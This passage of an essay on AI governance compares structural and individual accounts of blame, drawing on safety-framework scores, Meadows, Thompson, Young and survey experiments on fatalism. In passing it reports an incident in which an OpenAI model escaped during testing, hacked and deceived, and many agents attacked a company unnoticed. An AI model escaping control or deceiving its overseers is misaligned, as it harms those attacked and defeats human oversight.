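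An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious decisions such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several companies measured their own risk against that of competitors, which writes a multipolar trap into company policy because each company can relax its standards as the others do.

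The scores are based on documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than its documents suggest. They also date from before the Accord. But Stelling and colleagues found that a company copying its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where copying would raise the score from 20% to 75%. A board could adopt much of that practice without a scientific breakthrough or a treaty.

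California has tried to give such policies legal weight with SB-53, which requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach. But a vague promise is hard to break, so a developer that fears the fine has a reason to promise less. The Accord's minimum standards could have the same weakness, since the companies set them for themselves.

The Accord scores worst on survival. In 2023, Biden collected voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including five of the six that signed the Accord in 2026, and these already included testing by outside experts before release. When Apple joined in July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments cornerstones of responsible innovation. Two years later, Trump was asking for outside auditors.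 The Accord mentions that laws may follow. Amodei called the Accord "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The theory behind systemic levers

People who study complex systems have long argued that the easiest ways to intervene in a system are often the least effective. The best-known statement of this view is *Leverage Points* (1999), an essay in which the environmental scientist Donella Meadows ranked twelve places to intervene. She ranked numbers, such as tax rates and emission limits, lowest, although she thought they received nearly all political attention. She ranked information and rules higher, and the goals of the system and the beliefs behind those goals higher still.

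One of her examples of the power of information was a 1986 US requirement that factories publish how much hazardous pollution they released. It set no limits on pollution and no fines for it, but by 1990 reported emissions had fallen by 40%, though some of the fall may come from changes in how companies counted. A requirement to publish AI incidents would be the same kind of lever.

Meadows thought that replacing people usually achieved very little, because a new person with the same controls, in the same system and under the same rules, will get much the same results. This is a strong argument against a decision-level account that only names a culprit. But she made an exception for people at the top, such as President Reagan, who can sometimes change the system's purpose. At OpenAI, the chief executive could perhaps have changed the company's goals, but an on-call employee could not.

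She based her ranking on long experience with computer models of systems, and she called it tentative. It also fits badly with the five criteria. The belief that America must win a race is near the top of her list, but no official has a way to change it by January. Extending a testing period from eight weeks to ten belongs near the bottom, though it is easy to legislate. Requiring an outside test where none existed is a new rule, so it ranks higher, and it is still clear which legislature could pass it.

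The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein make a related argument in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). In the i-frame, a problem comes from the weaknesses of individuals, and the remedy is to help them choose better, for instance by making green electricity the default. In the s-frame, it comes from the rules and incentives under which everyone chooses, and the remedy is a tax, a ban or a new institution. Both men had worked on i-frame remedies for years, and they concluded that the effects were mostly small and that the approach had drawn attention and support away from larger reforms. They argued that companies opposed to regulation had encouraged this approach. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the "carbon footprint", inviting people to count their own emissions.

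An experiment that Loewenstein published with two colleagues in 2019 gives this some support. People were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a green default. The effect shrank when the researchers told them how little the default would achieve, which suggests that support fell because the default gave people false hope in a cheap remedy.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, see the same thing happening with AI. When a chatbot company adds a line saying its product can make mistakes, the job of catching them passes to the user. Commentators calculate how much energy it uses to thank a chatbot. Maitra and colleagues also argue that public debate has limited room, so discussing personal virtue leaves less of it for policy.

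This argument does not easily apply to naming powerful decision-makers. A user who stops thanking a chatbot changes almost nothing, but a chief executive can change a product that millions use, and a minister can change the rules for every product. Maitra and colleagues criticise blaming individuals, yet in the same article they name Sam Altman, OpenAI and the AI companion maker Replika. Chater and Loewenstein's case also depends on naming, because without BP their history would only describe researchers who happened to prefer small remedies.

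Part of the argument still applies to AI, though. A scandal about one executive can give people the same false hope as a green default. If OpenAI had dismissed whoever approved the restart of its tests in July, many people might have thought the matter closed, even though the next manager would have faced the same deadlines with the same unclear authority. Naming a person is more useful when people go on to ask what that person could change than when the matter ends with a resignation. No experiment seems to have tested whether anger at an AI executive lowers support for AI laws, and it could easily raise support instead.

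### Duties for many hands

A structural diagnosis becomes usable once somebody turns it into duties. The main difficulty is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in a 1980 article, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

Thompson rejected two easy ways to assign responsibility. The first is to hold whoever is at the top responsible for everything. A leader can then take full responsibility as a kind of ritual and face few consequences, as President Kennedy did after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The second is to blame the organisation as a whole, which gives no individual a reason to act differently next time. Sacks's remark about the six companies seems to combine the two.

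Thompson instead proposed judging each person by what they contributed and whether they had a valid excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. He did not think officials could clear themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same. An official who was easily replaced might have changed little by refusing, but that is a separate matter from responsibility.

In a later article, from 2014, Thompson put more weight on the people who design and oversee an organisation. An investigator may find twenty small mistakes, none serious enough to account for the disaster. It is better to ask who had the job of noticing that they could add up, and to give somebody that job if nobody had it. In August, OpenAI adopted rules on who must pass on a concern and who may approve a restart. These rules assign duties of the kind Thompson had in mind, although the company can rewrite them.

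British banks have had a version with legal force since 2016. After the financial crisis, in which senior bankers could often blame failures on other departments, Parliament made banks give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can act against that manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 they fined the chief executive of Barclays about £640,000 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous complaint. Regulators have brought few cases against individuals, so it is hard to say how much safer the banks are.

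A similar law for AI developers would score well on most of the criteria. It would specify who must act, take effect on a fixed date and still apply after a change of management, because the duty belongs to the post, but legislators would have to pass it first. The law would also be a structural measure that produces information about individual decisions, which is a good reason not to treat the two accounts as rivals.

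### Sharing responsibility without sharing blame

Thompson's method works inside an organisation, but the pressure to release agents early also comes from investors, customers, chip suppliers and governments, most of whom have broken no rule. The philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about problems like this in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), and clothing factories with terrible conditions were one of her main cases. Owners cut costs because retailers demand low prices, and retailers demand them because shoppers do. A court can punish an owner who locks the fire exits, but the conditions would continue under the next owner.

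Young argued that everyone whose actions help to sustain such an arrangement shares a responsibility to change it. Unlike guilt, this responsibility concerns what people should do next, and they can fulfil it only by acting with others. She did not want to abolish blame, which remains right for the locked exits. She offered four questions for working out how much a particular person or organisation should do: how much power it has over the outcome, how much it gains from the present arrangement (its privilege), how strong its interest in change is, and how well it can organise with others (its collective ability).

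Applied to the pressure to deploy under-tested agents, they give quite different answers for a chip maker, a developer and a regulator:

| | Nvidia | A leading developer | The European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Large over who gets computing power, small over how customers test agents | Very large: it sets the length of the tests, the agent's permissions and the release date | Large for models on the EU market, doubtful for models still in testing |
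| **Privilege** | High: it sells to competing developers, so it gains whoever is ahead | High: early release brings customers and investment | Low: it earns nothing from sales |
| **Interest in change** | Weak: a slower race could mean fewer orders, though a disaster could bring tighter controls | Mixed: it wants fewer incidents but does not want to slow down alone | Strong, though officials also want AI companies to invest in Europe |
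| **Collective ability** | High: few companies make the best chips, so few would have to agree | High: the Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly | High: it can bind all developers at once |

The developer has the clearest duty. It should test properly, name the person with the authority to refuse a release, and use the Accord's meetings to get its rivals to do the same. The Commission should say soon whether its powers cover escapes during testing, because developers cannot plan for a rule without knowing what it covers.

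An account limited to mistakes would hardly mention Nvidia, since it did not restart OpenAI's tests. But Nvidia has enough influence and money to help with verification, for example by designing chips that help auditors confirm how a developer uses its computing power. Governments already intervene in the supply of chips through export controls. Young's questions suggest that the company should do some of this verification work without waiting for an order.

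Young recognised that those with the most power to change an arrangement often have the least interest in doing so, while its victims have the most. She therefore gave victims a share of the responsibility for changing it, which some readers find unfair. The likely victims of harm from AI agents include hospitals and software companies, which have more influence than factory workers. A hospital, for example, can refuse to sign a contract for an AI agent until it sees the test results.

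Young's approach identifies actors that the other methods miss, but it sets no date and no penalty. In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that if people are never to blame for ignoring a forward-looking responsibility, they can ignore it year after year without consequence. At some point, neglecting a duty should become a fault. A legislature can set that point with a deadline. The six signatories of the Accord face their first deadline on 31 December, and so far they risk only their reputations if they miss it.

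## Whether systemic accounts make people fatalistic

Critics of structural accounts worry that constant talk of races, incentives and drift leads people to think complaining is useless. People who think this rarely complain, and if the Accord's signatories miss a deadline, their reputations will suffer only if enough people do. The worry is hard to test, partly because "fatalism" can mean several different things.

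### Four things called fatalism

- **The outcome is fixed.** AI will end in disaster (or in triumph) whatever anyone does.
- **I am powerless.** Somebody may be able to change the outcome, but I can't.
- **No policy would work.** Companies would evade any law, and rival countries would ignore any treaty.
- **Inevitability as an excuse.** Someone with real influence says the thing will happen anyway, and carries on with their own part in it.

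Fatalism, in the philosophers' sense, is the belief that the outcome is fixed whatever people do, and it is easy to confuse with a confident prediction. G. A. Cohen explained the difference in the 1980s, when defending Marx against the charge that it makes no sense to fight for a revolution that is bound to come. Marx thought socialism was inevitable because of what people would do, not regardless of what they did. An overwhelmingly strong army is sure to win, but it still has to fight. The "suicide region" argument has the same form, since it predicts disaster from the choices two governments will make, and the prediction would fail if they chose differently. A reader could still come away thinking that disaster is certain.

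Feeling powerless is often realistic. Hardly anyone can affect whether OpenAI restarts a test, but someone who knows this may still believe that a parliament could. The feeling does more damage when millions of people share it, because a petition needs many of them to sign.

Whether a policy would work is a factual question, and some policies would not, such as a lone pause by a company far behind the leader. A reader who learns this from an article and loses faith in that kind of pause is better informed. An experiment that counts every loss of faith in a policy as fatalism would wrongly count this reader as fatalistic.

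People can use inevitability as an excuse without believing in it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes politicians and lobbyists who cite the race with China to oppose regulation. They evidently think political action works, or they would not try to influence policy.

Fatalism can also result from losing. Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, wrote in prison in the 1930s that belief in historical necessity appeals to movements that keep being defeated, and that it can help them carry on, because they can tell themselves that history is on their side. Campaigners who watched a governor veto their safety bill may have started blaming the system for the same reason. So if a survey found that people who blame the system are more resigned, it would take an experiment to show whether the blame or the resignation came first.

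### Telling people that humans run AI

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social problems, has tested something close to a decision-level message. Its guide for campaigners, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), is based largely on three online survey experiments with 7,867 US adults in 2022 and 2023. Participants saw a short message for at least 30 seconds, then rated how much they agreed with various statements. A control group rated the statements without seeing a message.

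One message described the people behind every AI system, who choose the data, write the programs, check the results and decide how to use them. Its readers agreed 4.4% less than the control group with the idea that AI doesn't need humans. A longer version, which added that these people live in a biased society and pass its biases on, reduced agreement by 6.2%. In focus groups, participants who had read a plain definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data began to talk about it as something people could control.

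These are modest effects on a belief that is only loosely related to fatalism. Someone can know that thousands of engineers build AI and still think that nobody will stop them. The researchers also measured collective efficacy, people's confidence that they can solve a problem together, which is much closer to fatalism. Participants rated whether the government, companies and society as a whole could reduce bias in AI. But neither the guide nor the methods supplement published by the FrameWorks Institute gives the results. The supplement's charts show only data that support the guide's recommendations, so the effects on efficacy may have been too small to mention, though that is a guess.

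The missing results would be useful because the last of the three experiments also included two structural messages, one describing a system rigged for the wealthy and the other a system rigged for big corporations. The institute may therefore already have the data to compare a structural message with one about human involvement. The comparison would not be entirely fair, because both structural messages ended with an assurance that things could be different if people acted together.

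The guide also warns anyone who wants to name decision-makers that Americans already tend to think of technology as neutral and to blame any harm on "bad actors" who misuse it. They then focus on controlling those people and underrate regulation. The institute recommends saying that AI "echoes" social bias, but cautions that readers may take even this metaphor to mean the bias of individual programmers.

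The echo metaphor raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% when the message also described who holds power in society, and by 1.75% when it did not. In interviews, messages about systems of power led participants to suggest transparency rules and tighter regulation of the industry. If structural explanations made people give up, participants should have suggested fewer remedies.

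This evidence counts against a message that only names a culprit. It counts less against naming an executive or a minister, because people usually think of the "bad actor" as whoever used the technology, not the company that made it. A story about the executive who approved a release would at least shift the blame to someone with more power.

All of these messages were about bias, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods, and none described a catastrophe. They are also old, since the first experiment began in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The claim that AI doesn't work without people is harder to make after hundreds of agents attacked a company without their developer noticing. The institute also counted it as a success when participants stopped worrying that AI might take over. Someone who thinks that danger is real would want people to feel able to prevent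 it, and people who have stopped worrying have no reason to try.

### Whom viewers hold responsible

The classic experiments on explanation and responsibility used television news. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic reports, which follow a single case, from thematic reports, which describe general conditions. An episodic report on poverty might show a family that can't pay its heating bill, while a thematic one might show poverty rising nationwide as the government cuts its programmes. Iyengar put one kind or the other into an ordinary-looking news broadcast, showed it to volunteers on Long Island, and asked them what caused the problem and who should solve it.

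Viewers more often held society and the government responsible for poverty after thematic reports, and poor people themselves after episodic ones. The type of report made little difference for unemployment, which most viewers blamed on the economy either way. American television news was mostly episodic, and Iyengar concluded that this emphasis protected politicians from blame.

So general explanations can increase the pressure on people in power, contrary to what critics of structural accounts expect. But Iyengar's single cases were mostly about people who suffered from a problem or committed a crime, not officials who could have prevented it. A report about the minister who cut the heating subsidy would also follow a single case, and it might have made viewers angrier with the government than any statistic. People can also hold society responsible without expecting it to do anything.

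In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of articles about AI has a similar effect. They gave American readers articles about either recommendation systems or the models behind chatbots. One version described the technology as if it acted by itself, and the other avoided this, sometimes by mentioning the people involved. For example, one version called recommendation systems smart engines that make predictions, while the other called them algorithms "that companies use to make predictions". Readers then ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms.

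The wording made no clear difference to how responsible readers thought the developer was or how much they worried about humans losing control. Writers who make "the AI" the subject of their sentences may be doing less harm than their critics think, though Hou and colleagues allow that years of such language could have an effect that a single session would miss.

### Do gloomy stories stop people from acting?

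The largest relevant experiment is about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most of them read one of three statements about AI and automation by an invented politician:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
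- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

A control group of 3,304 people read nothing. In that group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The statements changed those figures as follows:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
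|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | up 4.0 points | down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no clear change |

The paper's subtitle is *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, but this is true of only two of the three statements. The pessimistic statement, which ought to have discouraged people most, increased demand for government action and barely changed willingness to sign. The reassuring and uncertain statements made people less willing to sign, mainly those without a settled opinion beforehand. The drop was largest in the United States, at about five points for each of the two statements, although the countries did not differ significantly.

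The experiment can't show how pessimism affects people when no remedy is offered, because the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers. The statements also described consequences, with little about who or what had caused them. Saying that one will sign a petition is also weak evidence that one will do it, since about 43% of all participants said they would but only around 3% did.

The evidence on catastrophe itself is thinner. Hou and colleagues had a separate group of 97 people read articles warning of disaster. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The loss of confidence looks like a step towards believing that no policy would work. But the researchers only compared answers before and after the reading, and they asked different questions about testing each time, which may explain some of the change.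 The readers' views on who was responsible for harm barely changed.

The audience at a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard became more worried and also more insistent on action. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of respondents agreed afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. This suggests they were not fatalistic, since people rarely give priority to a problem they consider hopeless. However, the respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the topic. The 70% is also an estimate of the risk if nobody intervenes, so it doesn't show how many of them thought intervention would work.

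In three experiments with 10,800 people, narratives about existential risk did not distract people from AI's present harms, such as bias, though one might also expect despair to make people lose interest in them (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x risk*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, reports that among 1,200 Americans, support for regulation seemed to depend even more on hearing that regulation would be effective than on fear. Fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. This broadly fits research on health campaigns. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues reviewed more than a hundred papers on frightening messages and found that the messages generally worked, and worked better when they also told people what they could do.

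*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. The paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. If so, people stop listening before they reach despair, and a more familiar example might help where a more hopeful message would not. The study compared topics, not explanations, so a structural account of job losses might still work well.

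### Doubt and hope in climate communication

Climate campaigners have argued about doom for much longer. In a global poll by Ipsos and the consultancy Futerra, a fifth of people under 35 thought it was already too late to fix climate change.

A 2019 survey study by Jennifer Marlon and colleagues distinguished between Americans who doubted that humanity would do enough about climate change and those who doubted that humans could do anything about it. The first group tended to show more support for climate policy and more readiness to take political action, while the second tended to show less of both. These are correlations, so the doubts may not have caused the difference. But they suggest that writers can be quite bleak about what AI companies will do if left alone, provided they don't imply that nobody could make the companies act differently.

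The biggest experiment, published in 2024 by Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team, compared eleven ways of encouraging climate action among about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information about the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share a message on social media more than any other approach, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees. A survey of opinions would miss this kind of discouragement, and most of the AI studies measured only opinions.

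Optimism can also discourage action. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions made people less worried, and so less motivated to do anything. The optimistic politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect.

Personal appeals don't always motivate people either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 parents read either a factual climate report or a letter from someone living in the future, in some cases their own child. The letters did no better than the report at raising support for climate policies or willingness to donate. In Vlasceanu's experiment, writing a letter to a child of the future raised support for climate policy by only 2.6 points, but this was more than any of the other ten methods achieved. Having people do something, even something small, may help,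 but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### What the polls of 2026 show

Americans are more pessimistic than optimistic about AI, but most still want the government to do more to regulate it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. In the same survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one.

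In several other countries too, people who worry about AI tend to want rules for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose survey included Brazil, China, Germany and India, found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than everyone else. If the people who run AI companies and ministries share this weaker preference, it may be a bigger obstacle than public fatalism.

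These figures make it unlikely that most people have given up, but they don't rule it out. Someone can say the government has done too little and also think that nothing it could have done would have helped. A pollster could find out by also asking how much difference strict regulation would make.

The biggest change the Annenberg Public Policy Center recorded was in opposition to new data centres in people's own areas, which rose from 49% in February–March to 61% in June–July. Views on the more abstract questions of regulation and AI's overall effect hardly moved. A data centre usually needs permission from a local body, and residents can phone its members or vote them out. Having such an obvious decision to oppose may make it easier for people to take a stand, although noise, water use and electricity bills are reason enough to object.

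People can also want regulation without hearing who decided what. Engagious, an American consultancy, played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to the attack on Hugging Face, and finally to future catastrophes. The report's summary of the attack is an accident account. It describes an OpenAI model escaping, hacking and deceiving, and mentions no decisions by anyone at OpenAI. The consultancy found that the sequence built support for safety rules in all four groups.

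### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested whether structural or decision-level accounts of an AI catastrophe make people more fatalistic, though such a study would not be very difficult to run.

Participants would read about the same disaster, perhaps a deadlier version of the hospital case, in articles of equal length with the same death toll. Half would read the structural account and half the decision-level one. Within each half, only some articles would add a remedy and evidence that it works. The remedy has to be the same in both halves so that researchers can separate its effect from that of the explanation. A law requiring eight weeks of tests and the signature of a named officer would fit either account.

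The questions should distinguish between kinds of fatalism. Researchers could ask for three estimates of the chance of a similar disaster in the next ten years: if governments and companies do nothing new, if they pass the law, and if they do everything they can. A reader who answers 60% all three times thinks nothing they do will change the risk, while one who answers 60%, 60% and 10% thinks only that this law won't reduce it. Researchers could also ask how much the reader, together with others, could contribute. Participants should also have the chance to make a small sacrifice, such as giving up part of their payment or taking the time to write to a legislator, since so few of those who promise to sign a petition do so.

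Studying ordinary readers can't show whether people in charge use inevitability as an excuse. To test this, the researchers could adapt the racing game that Fernández Domingos and Han used, so that unsafe choices also cost a bystander money. Players would read one of the articles first and afterwards explain their choices to the bystander. If readers of the structural account made unsafe choices more often and said the other player would have done the same anyway, the critics would have good evidence for their complaint.

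The study would have to be large, because a single text usually changes little. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which people who read that job-threatening AI would arrive as early as 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than people given a distant date. Researchers would need roughly 4,300 readers for each explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in willingness to sign a petition, which is about the size of the difference Battiston and colleagues found. They would need several times as many to show that the remedy changes that difference.

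If the structural article made readers more fatalistic only when it left out the remedy, the omission would be at fault, and writers could correct it with a paragraph. If it did so even when it included the remedy, the critics would be right about structural explanation itself. The decision-level article could fail too, if its readers wanted the chief executive dismissed but cared less about the law. Researchers should also ask the questions again a couple of months later. When Battiston and colleagues did so with 2,991 of their participants, the three statements no longer affected what people wanted from the government.
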